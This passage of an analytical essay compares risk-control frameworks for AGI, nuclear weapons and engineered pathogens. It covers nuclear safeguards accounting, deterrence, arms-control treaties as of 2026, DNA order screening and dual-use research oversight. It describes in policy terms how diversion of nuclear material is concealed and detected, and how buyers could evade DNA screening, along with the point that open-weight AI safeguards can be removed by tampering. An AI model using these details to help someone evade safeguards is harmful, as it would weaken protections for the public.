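Integration with society has almost no counterpart for pathogens, reactors or warheads. The proposals assume that the hazard is an agent, meaning something that chooses actions to achieve its aims. Laws can influence such an agent if it expects to gain from obeying them, and education might change its aims. A virus or a reactor has no aims, so it can't respond to a contract, a threat of punishment or education.

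The people who control these technologies do have aims, and liability laws and trade can influence those aims. But these people already belong to society, so influencing them isn't integration in the survey's sense. Sotala and Yampolskiy were asking whether the technology itself could become a member of society.

Merging with machines also assumes that the technology competes with people, since its purpose is to stop AGIs from outperforming them. Warheads don't compete with people in this way. The closest biological equivalent is vaccination, which changes the human body to cope with a threat. But vaccination doesn't make people more like the virus, and they aren't competing with it for jobs or political power. The wider heading, "enhance human capabilities", transfers a little better. Some writers covered by the survey hope that more intelligent or more moral people would handle every dangerous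 technology better, though Sotala and Yampolskiy note that better problem-solvers could also invent new dangers more easily.

### Is it enough to make some systems safe?

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that making only some AGIs safe will not prevent a catastrophe, a point they consider often forgotten. A complete solution must ensure that most or nearly all AGIs are safe, or stop the others from doing considerable harm. Confinement alone fails this test because it helps only with AGIs built by cautious teams.

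How far the point holds depends on how likely each unsafe system is to cause a disaster. If n unsafe systems remain and each has an independent probability q of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose there are 100 unsafe systems and engineers make 90 of them safe. If each unsafe system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe falls from about 63% to just under 10%. If each has a 50% chance, the overall chance falls only from near certainty to 99.9%. Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument is therefore strongest if a powerful AGI without safeguards would probably be disastrous, as they feared. Partial coverage helps much more if most unsafe systems would do no serious harm.

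The point hardly applies to reactors, because the damage from an accident is mostly regional. Each improved reactor protects the people around it even if others remain dangerous.

Gaps in adoption matter more for pathogens, because one escaped virus can copy itself and spread around the world. Partial adoption still helps against accidents. Any given laboratory is unlikely to start a pandemic in a given year, so better containment in most laboratories would remove much of the risk. It helps less against deliberate attacks, because the attacker can choose the weakest point. If 90 of 100 DNA companies screen their orders, a terrorist can look for one of the other ten. A safe strain can sometimes protect people from a dangerous one, as in live vaccines, which is close to the survey's idea of safe AGIs that restrain unsafe ones.

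Locks on one state's nuclear weapons do not prevent an unauthorised launch of another state's weapons, and no lock prevents a launch that the government has ordered. But only nine states have nuclear weapons, so it is at least imaginable that all nine could lock theirs. Each state also has a selfish reason to want its rivals' weapons locked, because it could be the target of an unauthorised launch.

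Today's "open-weight" AI models add a difficulty, because their developers publish the numerical values that make them work. Anyone with suitable equipment can then run a copy and try to alter it. Relying on a safeguard inside such a model is like handing out copies of a weapon and relying on its lock, when every recipient can work on it in private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers generally do not report tests of whether their safeguards survive tampering. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones, so a safeguard inside the leading closed models may delay misuse of a new capability by less than a year.

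For this reason they call for more research on societal resilience, and for measures that act later on the path to harm, including worldwide screening of DNA orders. Such screening doesn't depend on every AI model being safe, because a supplier can refuse a dangerous order whether the customer planned it with a closed model, an altered open one or no AI at all.

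## How do nuclear responses fit these categories?

Nuclear specialists have their own categories, which are older than most of the general schemes. They sort measures mainly by the event each is meant to prevent.

| Category | What it should prevent | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | A deliberate attack by another state | Forces that could retaliate after an attack |
| Arms control | Arms races, surprise attacks and misunderstandings between states that keep their weapons | Warhead ceilings, crisis hotlines |
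| Non-proliferation | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | IAEA inspection, export controls, promises to defend allies |
| Disarmament | Any use of the weapons, by getting rid of them | Dismantling warheads |
| Nuclear security | Theft, sabotage and unauthorised use | Guards, coded locks |
| Nuclear safety | Accidents | Containment buildings, operator training |
| Liability | Careless operation and victims without compensation | Compulsory insurance |
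| Civil defence | Deaths in the aftermath of an explosion | Shelters, evacuation plans |

Non-proliferation policy tries to limit both the supply of nuclear technology and the demand for nuclear weapons. Governments limit supply by refusing to export sensitive equipment and by having inspectors check civil nuclear material. They reduce demand by making the weapons seem unnecessary, for example by promising to defend an ally or by agreeing with neighbours to keep their region free of them. Supply controls may only delay a determined government, and a government that doesn't want the weapons needs much less monitoring.

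The categories overlap because one measure can have several purposes. The American promise to defend Japan is meant to deter attacks and also gives Japan less reason to build a bomb. But the promise relies partly on American nuclear weapons, so it conflicts with disarmament. A treaty that cuts warheads could be arms control or disarmament, depending on whether the parties intend to stop at the lower number.

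The first six categories in the table belong mainly to the prevention layer. Civil defence comes later, and governments have done little about it internationally. Rhodes and Kemp expect 80–95% of people within one to four kilometres of a nuclear explosion in a major city to die at once, so shelters and evacuation would mostly help people further away. Emergency networks exist for reactor accidents, but Rhodes and Kemp find it unclear whether these could cope with a war, especially if the fighting had damaged them.

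### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the most precisely specified of these measures. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA sets out the terms and quantities involved. In outline, the system has four steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility, including where material enters, moves and leaves.
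2. The operator keeps accounts for each part of the facility and periodically measures everything there.
3. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count and measure items, and take samples for laboratory analysis. They also use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits.
4. The agency works out whether measurement error can explain any discrepancy, and then decides whether it has found signs of diversion.

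The accounts lead to a figure called material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 4,000 kg and ships 3,900 kg. It should have 400 kg left. If the operator measures only 394 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg. Measurement error and plutonium stuck in the pipes can also cause a gap, so the MUF does not prove theft.

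Suppose the measurements have a combined standard error of 20 kg, or 0.5% of the plutonium received. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years, they should raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds about 33 kg. A thief who took 8 kg would set it off only about 11% of the time. Catching that theft 95% of the time, with the same rate of false alarms, would require a standard error of about 2.4 kg.

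Accounting works better for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, than for liquids and powders. The concealment methods that the IAEA looks for include hiding a diversion within the material unaccounted for (MUF), borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, and replacing stolen fuel with dummies. Inspectors therefore need seals and cameras as well as accounts.

### Significant quantities and timely detection

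The 8 kg in this example is what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium. This is roughly the amount at which the agency can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during manufacture. An inspection goal has a quantity component, which is to find out whether at least one significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, and a timeliness component, which is to detect a sudden diversion of that size soon enough.

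How soon detection must happen depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The last column gives the agency's traditional detection goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
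| The same, in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

In the first row, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state that had secretly prepared everything else could make the metal parts before inspectors noticed the loss. However, the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested its equipment, and they leave out transport and weapon assembly. The agency also hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states from trying, though it calls the strength of this effect "essentially non-quantifiable".

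Critics also consider the quantities too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, to divide the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. If the NRDC is right, a state could divert enough material for several weapons without reaching one official significant quantity. But inspectors already struggle to detect 8 kg missing from a large plant, and 1 kg would be much harder to detect, so a lower figure would achieve little without better measurements or more surveillance.

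A more basic problem is that a state's accounts may be accurate but leave out a secret plant. In the 1990s, after the discovery of undeclared material and activities in some states, the IAEA set out to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to a model additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it. The agency now also designs a separate approach for each state, based on the technically plausible ways that state could obtain material for a weapon.

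Safeguards apply least to the states that already have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered only selected facilities in China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Those states can also withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of their agreements. In India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency checked only the items covered by its agreements with them. None of these arrangements includes inspecting warheads, so even within the nuclear domain, safeguards do not transfer from civil fuel to weapons.

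### Why nuclear material suits accounting

Safeguards depend on weapons-usable nuclear material being scarce and hard to make. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bomb-makers need to concentrate. A state needs reactors and chemical separation to make plutonium, or enrichment plants to make weapons-usable uranium. These facilities are expensive, and inspectors have a limited number of them to watch.

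Inspectors can also measure the material by weighing it, detecting its radiation and analysing a sample to find out which isotopes it contains. Finally, the material does not multiply by itself. Reactors can produce more plutonium, but only from other nuclear material and in a large installation, so a thief cannot secretly turn a stolen gram into enough for a bomb.

The system would have to change if any of these properties were absent. For example, if anyone could grow a kilogram of plutonium from a speck, plutonium accounting accurate to 8 kg would be useless. People who have proposed similar inspections for biology and AI have had to deal with this difficulty.

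### Deterrence keeps the danger it controls

Deterrence fits badly into a list of hazard controls. The first step in the hierarchy of controls is to eliminate the hazard, but deterrence requires keeping the weapons to discourage attack. In the classification by Willis and colleagues, deterrence would count as reducing the likelihood of war, but the same weapons increase the severity of any war that does happen.

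Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 1% chance each year of a war between great powers that killed 50 million people, and that a nuclear war would kill two billion. With these invented figures, a nuclear war is 40 times as deadly, so deterrence reduces expected deaths only if it lowers the chance of war by more than a factor of 40, to below 0.025% a year.

The historical record can't settle whether deterrence works. No nuclear war has occurred since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but if the chance of one had been as high as 1% every year, there would have been a 46% chance of getting through the following 77 years without one. The absence of nuclear war is therefore consistent with both very effective deterrence and moderately good luck.

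Supporters of deterrence can reply that no government can simply choose a world without nuclear weapons. A government that disarms alone leaves its rivals armed, and people would still know how to build the weapons even if every state gave them up. This is a good argument against disarming alone, but a weaker one against cutting arsenals together. Rhodes and Kemp want nuclear-armed states to make further reductions while taking care to keep deterrence stable. In practice, deterrence and arms control are often parts of the same policy, since a state may accept fewer warheads if it is sure that enough would survive an attack.

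Deterrence is a form of prevention, but classifying it that way doesn't show that other measures against nuclear war, such as disarmament or missile defence, can undermine it.

### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against missiles, even though a system that shoots down incoming missiles looks like a straightforward extra layer of protection. The treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

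Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and A builds a defence that can stop 80. If B attacks first with everything, 920 warheads get through and the defence hardly matters. But if A attacks first and destroys 900 of B's warheads, B can retaliate with only 100, of which 20 get through. The defence is therefore much more useful to A if A strikes first, which gives B reason to fear a first strike.

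B could respond by building more missiles. Only one in ten of its warheads would survive A's attack, so B would need 800 more warheads to make up for the 80 that A can now shoot down. B might also plan to fire earlier in a crisis, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. The negotiators hoped that limits on defence would reduce both the pressure to build missiles and the temptation to strike first.

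The basic case for missile defence is that it could save lives. When American leaders suggested limits in 1967, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin argued that systems which protect people were less objectionable than those which kill them. A defence too small to stop a large attack might still stop one missile fired by mistake, or a few from a country with a small arsenal. Interceptors can also make a first strike more or less attractive, depending on what they defend. If they protect missile silos instead of cities, they may strengthen deterrence, because more weapons would survive a first strike.

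Both sides have some historical support. The treaty did not end the arms race, since both countries kept adding warheads for years after 1972. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts how the 1986 Reykjavik talks on deep cuts, and even on eliminating nuclear weapons, broke down over American plans for missile defence. But the two governments agreed in 1987 to eliminate one category of missiles, and in 1991 to make large cuts in strategic arms.

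The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in 2010 it signed an agreement with Russia that lowered the limits on warheads. This counts against the simple prediction that more missile defence always leads to more warheads. However, Russia developed new kinds of missile to get past defences, and in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. The build-up that critics feared may therefore involve new types of weapon as much as larger numbers.

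### Weapons that must always work and never go off

Most safety devices can fail in a safe direction. If reactor operators are unsure what is happening, they can usually shut the reactor down, and the worst immediate result is a loss of electricity. A nuclear deterrent has no such default, because its owners want a weapon never to go off without authority but always to work when they give a valid order. American specialists call this the always/never problem.

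Requiring two officers to act together shows how the aims conflict, because it makes both unauthorised and authorised launches less likely. Suppose that one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders, and that 99 in 100 would carry out a valid order. If a launch needs two officers and they behave independently, the chance of an unauthorised launch falls to one in a million, while the chance that both carry out a valid order falls only to about 98%. This seems a very good trade-off. A third officer would lower the chance that a valid order is carried out to about 97%, to protect against an event that is already very unlikely. The officers also might not behave independently if they serve under the same rebellious commander.

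Coded locks involve a harder choice because somebody has to send the code, and an enemy might kill the people who hold it or destroy their communications. Governments can give the code to more people in advance, but this makes unauthorised use easier. For this reason, Britain has relied on procedures among its missile submarine crews rather than codes sent from shore.

The general taxonomies fit nuclear deterrence poorly because they count a measure as better when it makes harm less likely. By that standard, the best lock for a nuclear weapon would be one that nobody could open. No nuclear-armed government would install it because it would disable the deterrent, so anyone proposing better locks has to show that theirs would not. Measures that slow a launch face the same objection, although they might also give leaders time to recognise a false alarm.

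### Separate rules for reactors and weapons

Governments deal with reactors and weapons through largely separate regimes. A national regulator licenses civil reactors, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety commits its members to basic standards for nuclear power plants. Military authorities manage weapons under secret national rules, while treaties limit the number of weapons. Safeguards connect the two regimes because they are meant to keep civil material out of weapons.

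Liability belongs only on the civil side. International conventions and many national laws make the operator strictly liable for accident damage, so victims know whom to sue. They also require the operator to hold insurance or other financial cover. Many countries cap the operator's liability, which makes the risk insurable but leaves the public to bear any losses above the cap. The operator's financial incentive to be careful is therefore weakest for the worst accidents.

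Insurers can cover reactors because serious accidents are rare and don't usually happen at many reactors at once. If a policy covers $1 billion and the chance of a full claim is one in 100,000 each year, the expected cost is $10,000 a year. An insurer can spread that risk over many reactors. A nuclear war would bring all the claims at once and might destroy the insurers and courts. The Vienna Convention on civil nuclear liability reflects this limit by exempting operators from paying for damage that results directly from armed conflict.

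Military attacks on reactors and other civil nuclear sites do not fit this division. Safety measures such as better equipment may limit the release of radiation, and security measures such as guards may keep out saboteurs, but neither can be expected to stop an army. Restraining an army requires agreements between states, which the plant's operator has no part in negotiating. Such attacks were among the main subjects of dispute in nuclear diplomacy in 2026.

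### The treaties in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, so the treaty had limits but no inspections for its last six years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both governments still said they were keeping to the limits.

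Putin had offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not commit to this. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Trump called the treaty a bad deal that Russia was violating, and that his under secretary for arms control objected that it covered neither China nor Russia's shorter-range weapons. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also include Britain and France.

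Bringing China into a treaty is difficult because its arsenal is much smaller than those of Russia and the United States. China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, of which only 34 were deployed, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. A ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would not restrict China for a long time, while a freeze at present numbers would leave it permanently far behind. Russia and the United States would each have to explain why China should accept a freeze or why they should settle for the ceiling.

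SIPRI also estimates that Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, compared with about 1,770 for the United States. New START expired a month later, so its expiry did not cause the increase. Totals above the treaty's limit of 1,550 don't prove a violation, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The end of the treaty has clearly reduced information about nuclear arsenals. UNIAN's *Рекорд за 9 років*, a Ukrainian account of the same SIPRI research, mentions growing secrecy and gives the expiry as one reason.

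Talks on a replacement for New START had made little progress by the autumn. On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts, which may help in a crisis but do not limit weapons. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described half a year without arms control and an American refusal to discuss it under present conditions. In late September, the Kremlin complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

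On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for it and did not mention treaty negotiations. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same wording in 1985. Real cuts followed, so the new declaration isn't necessarily empty, but Reagan and Gorbachev were already negotiating about arsenals at the time.

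The NPT, by contrast, remains in force. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and the 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies a sentence about Iran as an important reason. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted the document say Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities.

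Negotiators had already removed much of the text's content by then. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that they had cut a direct call for a successor to New START and an expression of concern about North Korea's weapons. Even if the conference had agreed on the final draft, that draft would have done little to restore limits on the largest arsenals.

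People disagree about how much the failure matters. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", while the Russian foreign ministry did not regard it as a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames deadlock over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. If he is right, the rest of the treaty is in better condition than the result suggests. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which together make up most of the treaty's purpose.

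The members' legal obligations and the IAEA's safeguards agreements do not depend on a conference document, so inspectors can keep working where governments let them in. The attacks on Iran may do more lasting damage than the missing document. A government that accepts inspectors expects some security in return, and it may be less willing to show them its nuclear sites if it believes the sites could be bombed anyway.

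## How do biological responses fit these categories?

Specialists in biological risk start with whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, while nuclear specialists sort measures mainly by the event they want to prevent. *80 questions for UK biological security* (Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues, 2021) uses a British government definition of biological security that covers all three origins. The government's 2018 strategy divides the work into understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to the risks.

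### From natural outbreaks to deliberate release

The three origins form a spectrum because some cases fall between them. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and unexpectedly produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* (Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez et al., 2025) gives this as an example of dual-use research. The researchers meant no harm, but their published method might help someone cause harm deliberately.

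"Biosafety" usually refers to preventing accidents, and "biosecurity" to preventing theft and misuse, though some governments use "biosecurity" for the whole spectrum. The table shows roughly where six measures help.

| Measure | Natural outbreak | Accident | Deliberate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of farm and wild animals | Yes | Little | Little |
| Containment rules for laboratories | No | Yes | Partly, by making theft harder |
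| DNA order screening | No | Little | Yes |
| Wastewater surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad-spectrum vaccines | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker picks a pathogen they miss |
| Spare hospital capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last three measures help whatever the origin, because they deal with an infection that is already spreading or could spread. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that nearly every state has joined, also apply to disease "irrespective of origin or source" (Berman, 2026, *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*). A government that can't tell which origin is most likely therefore has a good reason to fund these measures. But surveillance and hospitals help only after some people have fallen ill, and the measures that could prevent the first infection are mostly specific to one origin.

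### A web of measures, from laws to norms

Arms-control scholars use the phrase "web of prevention" for the idea that no single measure is likely to stop the misuse of biology. The web usually includes the international ban on biological weapons, which has no verification system, along with national criminal law, export controls, secure laboratories, education for scientists and preparations that would make an attack less effective. Unlike the three defence layers, most of these measures operate at the same time. Someone who wants to misuse a pathogen might have to get past a suspicious colleague, a locked freezer and a supplier's questions, in any order. The idea is useful as a reminder not to rely on one treaty, but a minister would find it little help in deciding which measures to strengthen first.

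*Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), edited by the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker, sorts measures by how formally they bind people. Hard law includes treaties, statutes and export controls, while soft law includes voluntary guidelines and standards. Informal norms are expectations that scientists learn in training and from colleagues, such as speaking up about a worrying experiment.

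Tucker's scheme also offers some help in choosing between these. Tucker assesses how easily people could misuse a technology and how easily anyone could govern it. Ease of governance depends on whether the technology consists of equipment or knowledge, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread. A government can license a machine, for example, but can hardly license an idea that thousands of scientists already know. Norms matter more for knowledge, but they can be weak. Flores-Coronado and colleagues cite a 2014 study of 216 life-science journals from Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, none of which had a written policy on dual-use research.

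Hard law can be slow to change, and although it is usually considered stronger, a legally binding measure can still have little effect. *Governing the AI–biotech convergence* (Benjamin Trump, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing the biological weapons treaty requires consensus among all members, while an industry group can update a screening standard quickly. Liability is hard law, yet Berman considers it only a supplement to other rules for DNA suppliers. Victims might be unable to trace a pathogen back to an order, and a catastrophe would cost far more than any supplier could pay.

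### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, proposed a scheme based on timing in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expects advances in biotechnology to let thousands of people assemble a pandemic virus, and he doubts anyone could stop all of them forever.

- Delay slows the spread of dangerous knowledge and materials. Esvelt's proposals include screening all DNA orders, banning experiments that identify viruses able to cause pandemics, and making people liable for catastrophic accidents.
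- Detect means noticing any new pathogen early, by reading all the genetic material in samples from sewage or travellers instead of testing only for known diseases.
- Defend means keeping society running while stopping the spread, with very good protective equipment for essential workers and with cleaner indoor air.

Delay is a form of prevention, and detection is part of the response layer. Defence spans two layers, because clean air stops an outbreak from growing, while protecting the people who supply food, water and power also makes collapse less likely if it does grow. Vaccines have a smaller role than in many pandemic plans, because Esvelt fears that a virus released in several cities at once could spread faster than anyone could make and distribute them.

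Unlike "prevention", the word "delay" also implies that the measure will eventually fail. Suppose the chance of a deliberate pandemic is 2% a year and screening cuts it to 1%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such pandemic falls only from about 64% to 39%. But the average wait for the first one doubles from 50 years to 100, and much of the benefit depends on whether governments use the extra time to build defences.

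Benjamin Trump and colleagues also want to add detection and delay to the traditional pair of prevention and defence. Their "delay" means phased releases and temporary moratoriums that give regulators time to assess a technology, whereas Esvelt's mainly slows attackers. Neither kind of delay helps with natural outbreaks, but detection and defence are useful across the whole spectrum.

### How suppliers screen DNA orders

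Suppliers of nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) make molecules from genetic sequences that customers send as text. Berman describes two checks a supplier can carry out before shipping.

In the first check, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review any worrying match. In the second, staff look for evidence that the customer works for a real institution and has a legitimate use for the material, and they check that the customer is not on a sanctions list. If they still have doubts, they can refuse the order or report it to the authorities. A supplier can do both checks itself or pay a specialised company to do the sequence check.

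Lists of known pathogens can miss new dangers, including sequences designed with AI to look unfamiliar. Researchers are therefore developing software that estimates what a sequence would do, not just what it resembles. Suppliers are also starting to check shorter pieces, moving from an older standard of 200 nucleotides to a newer one of 50.

Stricter checks produce more false alarms. If one order in a million is dangerous and the software wrongly flags 1% of harmless orders, staff would have to examine about 10,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. A supplier that skips screening may win customers from suppliers that do it.

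Tests suggest that suppliers have not always been careful. A journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address in 2006, and MIT researchers showed in 2024 how easily they could order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Berman adds that even some members of the industry's own screening consortium do not screen consistently.

### Which screening rules are binding?

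Most of the rules that mention screening are still voluntary or only proposed.

| Rule | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Voluntary | 36 member companies, with about 80% of the world market |
| International standard ISO 20688-2 | Voluntary | Producers that adopt it |
| British government guidance (2024) | Voluntary | Suppliers and users |
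| US laws on dangerous pathogens and exports | Binding, but without an explicit duty to screen | Anyone who holds or exports listed material |
| US national screening policy (November 2026) | Binding as a condition of federal funding | Recipients of federal money for life sciences |
| US Senate bill S. 3741 | Introduced in January 2026 | US gene-synthesis suppliers |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025 | Sellers of listed products in the EU, wherever they are based |

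Sources disagree about what counts as a binding rule. Benjamin Trump and colleagues write that the United States, Germany and Singapore already have binding screening requirements. Berman, writing a few months later, finds that no country has made screening mandatory. Her account is more detailed and probably more reliable. It also suggests that the disagreement could come from export laws, because a supplier that needs a licence to export smallpox genes has to check whether an order contains any. Singapore's export law covers synthetic genes, but its domestic law on dangerous pathogens does not.

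The American policy of 5 November 2026 is the biggest recent change. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* To qualify, suppliers must check every order of 50 units or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers "benchtop" machines, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory and must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

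Berman cites an estimate that federally funded bodies make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, so funding gives the government considerable influence. But a supplier that sells only to privately funded customers has no obligation to screen. NTI also warns that a future administration could revise the policy and that NIST's work depends on available money. For these reasons, it wants Congress to pass a law covering every supplier. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require screening, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

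Scientists cautiously welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*. Esvelt thinks it will make misuse harder but finds some of the wording vague and worries about pieces of DNA too short for the rule to cover. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the new requirements don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

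### Why the least regulated supplier matters

A careful supplier protects the public only if a dangerous customer can't go elsewhere. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen perfectly and the rest don't screen. A buyer who tries one supplier at random will fail 80% of the time, but one who tries five has about a 67% chance of finding a supplier that ships the order. But if every supplier that screens also reports suspicious orders, the authorities will hear about 80% of such buyers after the first attempt.

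This protection fails if the buyer already knows which supplier to choose. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) therefore includes secrecy about the weak suppliers among the 2030 targets of the authors' organisation, the funder Sentinel Bio. Another target is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. This is stricter than a target of 80% of the market, because a few large companies can account for most sales while many small ones remain outside the consortium.

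National rules alone can't remove the problem. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Some of them already screen voluntarily, so that share doesn't measure how many are unsafe. Berman cites a 2021 index in which more than 100 of 195 countries had no biosecurity framework.

A worldwide treaty would be the most complete answer, but Berman considers one unlikely at present. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American conditions on market access might spread screening abroad without a treaty. This could work well for exporters that need American customers, but it would have much less effect on a small company that sells only in its own country.

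### Oversight of dual-use research

Screening controls who can obtain material, while research oversight covers what scientists may do with it. The modern American system of oversight began with a 2004 National Academies report, usually called the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The report identified seven types of experiment that deserve special care, such as making a vaccine ineffective, and it led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

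The first big test came when two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The board at first advised the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. In *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) conclude that publication is a poor stage at which to intervene, because scientists share results in many ways before a paper comes out. They would rather have experiments reviewed when researchers apply for public money, before there are any results to withhold.

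US policy has mostly taken that approach. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to review projects that combined one of 15 listed agents with one of the seven types of experiment. Later policies gave research institutions a role in 2014 and added guidance on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. The burden was small at first. Smith and Kamradt-Scott report that fewer than 800 of more than 50,000 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health involved a listed agent, and that reviewers classed only ten of the agency's outside projects as dual-use research of concern.

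However, a short list can miss important cases. The mousepox experiment produced one of the seven worrying results, but mousepox was not among the 15 agents. A 2024 policy combined the separate systems and covered more pathogens. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, largely abandons lists. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* explains that institutions must assess all life-science research by its possible results, whatever the organism. "Gain-of-function" research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The government will not fund work it considers "dangerous", meaning work that could seriously harm society and either aims to produce one of the listed results or has a substantial risk of doing so. Work that merely has the potential to produce such a result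 can be funded only after an independent body confirms that it falls outside the ban.

This would catch an experiment like the one on mousepox more reliably than a list of 15 agents. But it requires researchers to predict their results, and the mousepox team did not expect theirs. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and reviewers may also disagree about where a potential risk becomes substantial, whereas anyone can check whether a virus is on a list.

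### One experiment, two categories

Research funding is a broad category, since it can pay for vaccines or for experiments that enhance pathogens. The American government also uses funding much like regulation. It now refuses to fund some of those experiments, and it requires scientists who receive grants to buy DNA from approved suppliers.

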